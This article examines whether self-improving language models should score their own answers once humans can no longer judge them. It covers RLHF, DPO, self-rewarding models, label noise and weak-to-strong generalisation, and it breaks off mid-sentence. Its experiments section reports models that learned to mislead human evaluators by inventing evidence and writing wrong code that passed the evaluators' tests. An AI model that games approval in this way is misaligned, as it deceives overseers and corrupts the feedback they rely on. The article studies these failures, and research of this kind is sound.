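# Why self-improving language models avoid external reward models when humans can no longer judge their work

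## Reward models, self-improvement and the argument in outline

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers fit it to human judgments about which answers are better, then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. They used this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in training GPT-4, Claude, Llama 2-Chat and most other chat assistants of their generation. Some researchers argue that once a language model does better work than the people who judge it, a reward model fitted to those people's judgments stops being a useful guide, and the language model should score its own answers instead. Much of the dispute is about what a reward model learns.

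### How human feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it broad knowledge, both good and bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its replies, so later training has to select among the behaviours that the text made possible. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. They then turn to comparisons, because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one.

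The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. To get from labels to scores, developers assume that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some underlying quality $r(x,y)$, and that people choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

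Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change either answer's chance of winning. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scored answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the observed labels likely. Write $y_w$ for the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The loss, averaged over all pairs, is

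$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A reward model that scores the preferred answer 3 points above the other has a loss of about 0.05 on that pair, and one that scores it 3 points below has a loss of about 3.05. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often build the reward model from the fine-tuned language model, adding one layer on top that outputs a single number. The reward model therefore usually starts as a near-copy of the model it will later score.

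In the last stage the language model trains against these scores. In this role researchers call it the policy, meaning the thing that produces answers. The policy $\pi$ generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's answers drift from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the policy before this stage. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is there partly because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those people labelled.

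The reward model can be updated in this procedure. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that practitioners repeat the cycle, collecting new labels on the new policy's answers and refitting the reward model. But each refit needs people who can still label the answers well.

### Training on pairs without a separate scorer

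Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, and most self-improvement methods now build on it. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from a known result about the objective above. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it requires summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is infeasible in practice.

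The trick is to read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the labelled pairs and no reward model at all:

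$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward, a score based on how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards then differ by $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.14, and the formula gives the preferred answer only a 53% chance of winning. The loss is still high, so training continues to widen the gap. It gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

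DPO removes the separate scorer, but a human labeller, a reward model or the policy itself still has to judge which answer in each pair is better. Because any of them can do this, DPO is convenient for a self-improvement pipeline, a repeated loop in which a model produces answers, has them scored and trains on the result without new human labels. In a typical round the model writes several answers to each prompt, a scorer picks out the best and the worst, and DPO trains on those pairs. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, mention an earlier version of this loop that used a fixed, external reward model as the scorer. They replaced that model with the policy, prompted to grade its own answers out of five, and left the loop otherwise much as it was. The dispute is about which scorer to use.

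### The superalignment regime

The word "superalignment" comes from OpenAI. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2023 text by Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI paper, thanks Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever in its acknowledgements for "their vision of superalignment". Definitions of the term usually concern a whole system. For example, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the problem as keeping AI systems much more intelligent than humans in line with human values and intentions.

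That definition is too coarse for a question about reward models, because a model surpasses its judges on some tasks before others. Its users may easily tell which of two dinner recipes is better, but not which of two long proofs contains the error. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a closer definition in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*. They define superalignment as learning from noisy labels when a task has become too complex for experts to annotate and the model is stronger than the experts, who then can no longer reliably tell which of two responses is better.

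The superalignment regime is the range of tasks on which unaided people cannot reliably tell a better model output from a worse one. A model can be inside the regime on one task and outside it on another. A task is clearly outside the regime if labellers pick the better answer 95% of the time and clearly inside it if they do so 52% of the time, but there is a wide range in between where the boundary is unclear. The definition specifies unaided people because someone with a good tool for finding bugs may be able to judge a program that they couldn't judge alone.

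The definition concerns judging, which is often easier than doing. Someone who could never write a good novel can still prefer one novel to another. RLHF exploits this gap, which lets a model surpass people at producing answers well before it enters the regime. Kim and colleagues' formal definition instead covers tasks that people cannot *solve*. When they explain why human supervision becomes infeasible, though, they add that people may be unable even to verify a solution, and this inability to verify is what would undermine a reward model. They also worry that people may not foresee which tasks and situations will need supervising, a problem the regime leaves out.

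### What "external" can mean

An external reward model is separate from the policy and does not update with it. An off-the-shelf reward model is an external one that other people trained earlier, on other models' answers, and that a developer uses unchanged. Both definitions leave open how separate the reward model is. It may have its own weights, its own training data, or its own evidence about which answers are right, and it can have one of these without the others.

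*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's ranking of its own answers with the ranking by a copy saved one training round earlier. The older copy has separate weights, which further training of the policy does not change, but the newer model started from whatever the older one had learned. Disagreement between them may well be a useful sign of uncertainty, but the older copy has no information about the right answer that the newer one was never exposed to.

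A scorer can also have its own training data without having independent evidence of which answers are better. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, the process is roughly as Yuan and colleagues describe it: a language model gives feedback on responses, developers fit a reward model to that feedback, and they then use this fixed, separate reward model to train the policy. The reward model has its own weights and learns from its own set of comparisons, but the verdicts in those comparisons are a language model's judgments, guided by principles that people wrote. The principles carry some human input, but no person or test has established which of two particular answers is better.

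In the reverse case, a scorer has outside evidence but no weights of its own. In Yuan and colleagues' self-grading model, a single network writes the answers and judges them. Before the loop begins, it trains on 1,630 examples of judging, each kept only if its scores ranked the answers as human annotators had. Human evidence therefore enters the system without a separate reward model. The same is true of ordinary DPO on human labels, where the implicit reward is part of the policy.

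The argument about superhuman models depends on whether a reward signal provides evidence of quality. On a task that people judge well, an off-the-shelf reward model gives the policy information compressed from many human verdicts. On a task in the superalignment regime, the same reward model still has its own weights and data, but the verdicts it learned from provide little evidence of quality. A test suite for a program has no weights and learned from nothing, yet it can still show that an answer is wrong.

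### The argument

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, open their January 2024 paper by claiming that "to achieve superhuman agents, future models require superhuman feedback". They argue that reward models trained on human preferences may be "bottlenecked by human performance level", and that frozen reward models cannot improve while the policy trains.

1. Above some level of difficulty, people cannot reliably tell which of two outputs is better.
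2. A reward model fitted to their judgments inherits that limit.
3. An off-the-shelf reward model got its scores in the same way, at an earlier date, and stays fixed while the policy changes.
4. A model's own judgment improves as the model does.
5. So the model should supply its own reward.

Few people in the field would dispute that some tasks are too difficult for humans to judge reliably. Casper and colleagues list this among the *fundamental* problems of RLHF, meaning those that only a method other than RLHF could fully solve. Researchers don't yet know how difficult a given kind of task must be before human judgment becomes unreliable.

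The inheritance claim (premise 2) has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose four labellers in five prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. On that pair taken alone, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the wrong answer scores $\ln 4$, about 1.39 points, higher. Those scores predict approval perfectly, which is what the reward model is trained to do. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a policy can exploit the difference between human approval and true quality, because the reward model learns from approval. Huang and colleagues add that the standard training objective tacitly assumes perfect preference data. But a reward model fits thousands of pairs at once, and what it learns from the clear ones may correct its scores on the unclear ones, so whether inheritance holds strictly is an empirical question.

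Yuan and colleagues offer a measurement in support of the claim that a model's judgment keeps improving (premise 4). They compared their model's verdicts with held-out human rankings from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the replies. After the initial training, the model ordered 78.7% of the pairs of replies as people had. This rose to 80.4% after one round of training on its own labels and to 81.7% after a second. None of the extra training data looked like judging exercises, so the researchers suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general.

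Self-training improved the model's judgment, but much less than the human-checked examples did. Before the model had seen any examples of judging, it agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. The human-checked examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added another 3.0. The experiment measured agreement with human rankings, so it covers only tasks that people can still judge and doesn't show whether the improvement would continue beyond them. Yuan and colleagues call their findings preliminary and expect the effect to level off in realistic settings.

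The inheritance claim and the improvement claim are in tension, because the self-grading model also learned to judge from human rankings. If models strictly inherit the limits of the people who labelled their data, the policy should inherit them too, and its self-reward would be just as limited. If they do not, a separate reward model might also become better than its labels. The argument therefore needs a difference between the two that favours the policy. General knowledge from pretraining is not enough, because developers usually build the reward model from the same pretrained network. Yuan and colleagues instead rely on their judge changing with the policy in every round, so that getting better at answering can also make it better at judging, while a frozen reward model stays the same.

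Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion needs two more assumptions. The first is that the model already judges the tasks in question better than the external reward model does, since a judge can keep improving and still be the worse one. The second is that there is no other source of reward. A proof checker, for example, is not based on human preferences or the policy's own judgment, so tasks where something like it is available have a third option besides a human-trained scorer and self-reward.

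### Three reasons for leaving the external reward model out

Not all self-improvement researchers leave out the external reward model because of this argument. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up by a group that again included Meta researchers, gives two reasons, that human data is expensive and slow to collect and that human ability limits how good the data can be. The second is the ceiling that Yuan and colleagues had in mind. The first is about money, and it would apply just as well to tasks that any labeller could judge correctly. It would no longer hold if labels became cheap, and it is a weak reason to avoid off-the-shelf reward models, because somebody else has already paid for the labels.

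A third, much weaker reason is that some papers define their setting to exclude outside scorers. Wang and colleagues, for example, call external reward models "not feasible" in self-rewarding training, although they run one as a comparison. Such a rule is legitimate for studying how far a model can get alone, but it is not evidence that an external reward model would have done worse.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* both invoke superhuman AI in their opening paragraphs, but both measure progress largely on AlpacaEval, a benchmark made up mostly of everyday chat requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts by hand, without knowing which model had written which, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's. They could do this only because people can judge such answers. The results are therefore good evidence for the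 cost argument, that a model can improve with few human labels. They support the ceiling argument only if the same improvement occurs on tasks that nobody can grade.

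## When people can no longer tell which answer is better

The argument's first premise is that some tasks are too hard for people to judge reliably. Human feedback on these tasks can fail because judging is too expensive, or because the judgments are noisy or systematically wrong. Researchers often describe all three problems with a word like "infeasible", although a developer can fix the first two by spending more.

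### Cost, noise and systematic error

Sometimes people could judge answers correctly, but only with more time or expertise than the developer will pay for. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation becomes more expensive as models reason for longer and act over more steps. They distinguish this problem of cost from tasks near or beyond expert difficulty, where evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors.

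Noise means people make mistakes in both directions and disagree with one another. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three PhD-level social scientists rated 280 runs of AI-assisted research without knowing which set-up produced each run. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

Collecting more labels can compensate for labellers' random errors. If each labeller picks the better answer 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of 65 labellers will be right about 95% of the time. If each is right only 52% of the time, the same reliability takes about 1,700 labellers. The number needed keeps growing as accuracy falls towards 50%, where the votes contain no information about which answer is better.

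Systematic error is different because the labellers share it. If 60% of them prefer the *worse* answer on some kind of question, a majority vote of 65 will be wrong about 95% of the time, and hiring more labellers makes a wrong verdict more likely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task hard to supervise when human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through this medium, so a poll of them would have given a clear but wrong answer.

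Human feedback is infeasible when labellers share an error or do no better than chance, and merely expensive otherwise. A developer can't tell which case applies from high agreement between labellers, because people who share a mistake also agree.

### Experiments on human judges

A shortage of time can also cause systematic error, when judges all fall back on the same shortcuts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models with human-feedback methods and asked people to check answers from before and after the training. In the question-answering task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide between two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces), after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could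 run their own tests.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from human judgments of the same task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' replies. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

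| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

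The models' actual correctness barely improved. Once the model had trained on the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the ones written before training, so they hadn't become lazy.

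The programming results suggest that the evaluators shared errors. Their verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63 but with actual correctness at only 0.49. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, so much of their agreement must have come from something other than correctness.

But people could still judge these tasks. The answer key for the reading questions came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and the evaluators' approval of wrong answers then rose far less. Training on an imitation of the evaluators' approval had taught the model to exploit weaknesses they already had. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that when a model is optimised for human approval, the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers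 are least likely to catch.

More time doesn't always help people find flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had labellers at OpenAI write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labellers then listed every fault they could find, with no time limit. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time, or 45% when a model suggested criticisms. The suggestions helped because people could recognise flaws they had failed to find.

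Both experiments used very old models, but newer studies of human judges find similar failures. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually right. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after consulting it. The model alone scored 75%, so a developer would have got slightly more accurate labels from the model's own answers than from the participants' final answers. When the model was wrong, people still moved towards its answer, though only about half as far as when it was right.

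In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants research a model's answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people write Python functions with a coding agent and found that confidence was just as poor a guide. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks missed. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5, so a developer could not have removed the bad labels by keeping only the confident ones.

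Developers could still prevent much of this failure by paying for skill, time and practice. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. But experts also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

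To score the judges in these experiments, somebody had to plant the flaw or already know the right answer. The experiments therefore show how people judge near the edge of the superalignment regime. Deep inside that regime, researchers could not score the judges unless a mechanical check or later events supplied the answer. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary judges in ordinary conditions make confident mistakes, but much weaker evidence that no human judge could do better.

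### Mathematics, persuasion and research in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Experts usually take months or years to review a single major result. About 42% of the main results came with proofs that a computer could check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and people had to judge the rest.

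OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Infobae reports that outside experts found the error, but OpenAI says its own internal audit found it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

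There was clearly more in the release than ordinary review could handle, but mostly because mathematicians have too few hours. A mathematician can recognise a sign error on reaching it, and somebody reached this one within a day or so. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) gives stronger evidence of the superalignment regime. It describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. People can't judge a proof they can't follow, but it is unclear whether the mathematics was too hard for him or just badly written.

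Judges may also be open to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found AI systems more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, even when the experts had prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, experts could tie with an AI system limited to human speed and message length. This is worrying for anyone whose only evidence about an answer is the argument that comes with it. But the experiments measured persuasion, not accuracy, and someone persuaded of a true claim has not made a mistake.

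The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers judged that the agents had made no substantial progress on the research questions.

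Experts could therefore judge long, open-ended AI work in July 2026, at least in these two cases. They were unusually well placed to do so because they had already spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design partly because they consider blind peer review overstretched and inconsistent. The agents' work was also worse than the graders' own, so we can't tell from these cases whether experts could rank two pieces of research that are better than their own.

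### Judging is easier than producing

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that people will be able to judge models' work for longer than the premise's supporters suggest, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Saunders and colleagues compare this to the idea in computer science that verifying a solution can be much easier than finding one. Suppose a puzzle asks for true-or-false values for nine variables that satisfy a list of conditions. There are 512 combinations to search, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going down the list. A model could be far better than people at solving larger puzzles of this kind, and people would still be very good at judging its solutions.

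The comparison works less well when the judge has to establish that an answer has no flaws. One bug is enough to show that a program is wrong, but to conclude that it is correct, a reviewer has to search for bugs and decide when to stop. This is why the labellers in the 2022 experiment could recognise flaws that they had missed. How well people can judge work they could not produce themselves therefore depends on the task.

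Mathematical proofs are a favourable case for the sceptic. Each step either follows or doesn't, and someone who could never have discovered a proof may still be able to check it. This does take expertise. When OpenAI shared its attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. But a specialist with enough time can do that review, so people lose the ability to judge proofs only when the proofs become too long or too strange for any specialist to follow. Proof-checking software can delay that point further.

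A long software change is harder to judge. The Python study covered single functions, so applying it to a change across many files is guesswork, but its catch rate illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a reviewer has a 39% chance of catching each hidden defect, independently of the others. The reviewer then has about a 92% chance of finding at least one defect in a change with five, and will usually send it back. A change with a single defect gets through 61% of the time. Reviewers can therefore tell poor work from good work long after they can no longer tell good work from flawless work, and a better model produces more comparisons of the second kind. A real change also contains far more code to search, and some defects appear only when distant parts interact. However, people readily notice failures once the software runs and something visibly breaks.

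When a policy's effects take years to appear, judging a recommendation is nearly as hard as producing one. A judge can catch bad arithmetic or an overlooked law, but to decide which of two competent recommendations is better, the judge has to predict their consequences, as the adviser did. Bowkis and colleagues observe that science has often recovered from poor judgment because researchers test ideas and abandon those that fail. This works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. They are writing about AI safety research, but policies with delayed effects present a similar problem. The evidence arrives long after a developer needs to label one recommendation as better, and even then nobody observes what the rejected policy would have done.

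Such tasks may be in the superalignment regime even before any model gives superhuman advice, because people already struggle to rank the recommendations of human experts. When labellers compare two such recommendations, their preference mostly reflects which argument they found more convincing.

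## What a reward model can learn from unreliable labels

A reward model fits one scoring rule to thousands of human judgments, so it can be more or less accurate than the labels it learns from, depending largely on whether the labellers' mistakes are random or shared. The argument's second premise, that a reward model inherits the limits of the people who labelled its data, therefore may not always hold.

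### Random errors average out and shared errors stay

Suppose that comparisons fall into kinds that the reward model can tell apart, and that on one kind labellers pick the better answer with probability $p$. Let $d$ be the reward model's score for the better answer minus its score for the worse one. With unlimited labels, the average Bradley-Terry loss on this kind of comparison is

$$L(d) = -\,p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

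The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - p$. It is negative while $\sigma(d)$ is below $p$ and positive once $\sigma(d)$ is above it, so the loss is lowest where the two are equal:

$$\sigma(d^*) = p, \qquad d^* = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the standard solution of a logistic regression, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as one. The best gap $d^*$ is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when $p$ is below it, so an ideal reward model gives the higher score to whichever answer most labellers prefer. If labellers are right 55% of the time on some kind of comparison, the model ranks every such pair correctly, and if they are right only 40% of the time, it ranks every such pair wrongly.

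Suppose people label 1,000 comparisons, 600 easy and 400 hard. They are right on 90% of the easy ones. On the hard ones, they either do slightly better than chance or share a mistake that leaves them right only 40% of the time.

| | Correct labels, easy | Correct labels, hard | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of an ideal reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 55% of hard pairs | 540 of 600 | 220 of 400 | 76% | 100% |
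| Right on 40% of hard pairs | 540 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 70% | 60% |

The labels differ by 6 points, but the reward models trained on them differ by 40. When the labelers share a mistake, the reward model is worse than the labels it was trained on, because it learns the majority's answer to the hard pairs, which only a minority got right.

Measuring how often labellers agree would not reveal the difference. Two people who err independently at these rates would agree on 69.4% of comparisons without the shared mistake and on 70.0% with it.

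So the premise is wrong about random error, and if anything it understates the problem of shared error. But the result depends on two assumptions that matter in practice.

The first is unlimited data. Real datasets often have one label per pair and few pairs of any rare kind, so a reward model has to combine evidence from comparisons that are similar but not identical.

Experiments with artificial errors suggest that this pooling works well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels after random noise had changed 33.6% of them. The reward models followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though less tightly, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted picked the better answer 80.4% of the time on RewardBench,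 a standard test for reward models. This was close to its result with clean labels. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety.

None of this tests shared mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* includes a condition called systematic noise, but this consistent shift in calibration doesn't make most labellers prefer the worse answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses a more realistic simulation, in which errors are more likely when two answers are close in quality. The simulated labeller is right with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in quality and $\beta$ here sets how careful the labeller is. For any positive $\beta$ that probability is above one half, so the majority is right about every pair by construction. Huang and colleagues also refer only to noisy labels, without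 separating mistakes that most labellers share from mistakes that leave the majority right.

The other assumption is that the reward model can tell easy comparisons from hard ones. Suppose it can't, but can still recognise the better answer. It then has to apply one rule to all 1,000 comparisons. Even with the shared mistake, the labels favour the better answer 70% of the time overall, so the model learns to prefer the better answer everywhere and is right on all 1,000. A model that could tell which pairs were hard would learn to repeat people's mistakes on them. It would predict the labels better but choose the better answer only 60% of the time.

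### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The best-known reply to the inheritance premise came from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let small models stand in for fallible people and large models stand in for superhuman ones. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure is the share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling that the larger model closes:

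$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, was right on 56.6% of images. A stronger vision model reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, so it recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or about 42% of the gap.

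The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that had gone through pretraining only, with training compute spanning seven orders of magnitude.

| Task family | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident answers, even against the labels: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
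| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling on ChatGPT comparisons | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training first on the text of the answers, without the preferences: 10 to 20 points more |

The large models beat their supervisors in almost every setting, so a model does not strictly inherit its labellers' limits. But they did worst on reward modelling, the task at issue here. A student that recovers a tenth of the gap is only slightly better than its labels. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They listed the difference between reward modelling and the other tasks as an open question.

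Unreliable labels can train a reward model because a pretrained model that can write complicated code probably already has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of the many things the model knows about the code the developer wants it to report, and labels with many errors can do that.

### Why imitation is the central worry

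A single small model gives the same verdict every time it sees the same example, so all of its errors are systematic. Burns and colleagues accept that, with infinite data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should therefore imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. The student's advantage comes from seeing limited data and from pretraining, which makes the right rule easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes.

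Their measurements fit this account. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy on reward modelling rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 points more of the gap, but a developer needs correct labels to find the peak. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which suggests that they were copying some errors.

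Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. Human errors are probably easier to copy, and if so, this result is not encouraging. During pretraining, the GPT-4 models had little reason to learn how a much smaller network misclassifies things, but they read an enormous amount of text by people, including their mistakes. A model that predicts human opinion very well could satisfy its training objective by reporting what a person would say about an answer, even when it has better information. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their analogy between small models and human supervisors, and say it may inflate their results. They also tested students with artificial supervisors, and found that errors a student could not easily reproduce, such as random ones, did less damage than errors it could reproduce exactly.

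Another weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the large models may have seen many of the correct answers in their pretraining text. Superhuman knowledge would not appear there as ready-made answers, so it might be harder to elicit. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this, because its student model had seen no class labels before it was trained on the weak ones.

Later theory has mostly explained these results rather than improved on them. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes the gains to the student correcting wrong labels and extending the supervision to cases the labels covered poorly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective. It advises against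 training for long on weak labels. Both accounts are compatible with a student that handles scattered errors well but consistent ones badly.

A developer can also throw the unreliable labels away. In the worked example, discarding the 400 hard comparisons also removes the shared mistake, and the developer can hope that what the reward model learns from the 600 easy ones carries over to hard cases. Burns and colleagues tried something similar with chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings are based on how human players fare against them. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models did better on the language benchmarks, where training on easy examples alone often worked well.

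Bowkis and colleagues point out that this approach is attractive because, if transfer from easy to hard tasks were predictable, nobody would need to evaluate the hard ones. But developers can confirm that predictability only by evaluating some hard tasks, which they were trying to avoid.

### A very small labeller that matched people

Burns and colleagues measured whether a reward model picked the right answer, but did not train a policy on it. Tao and Li (2025) did train policies in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, and got a much more favourable result. They started from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations, where crowd workers had chosen the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on half of the human labels, and used its implicit reward to label the other half. They then trained larger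 models with DPO on either the small model's labels or the human labels for the same pairs.

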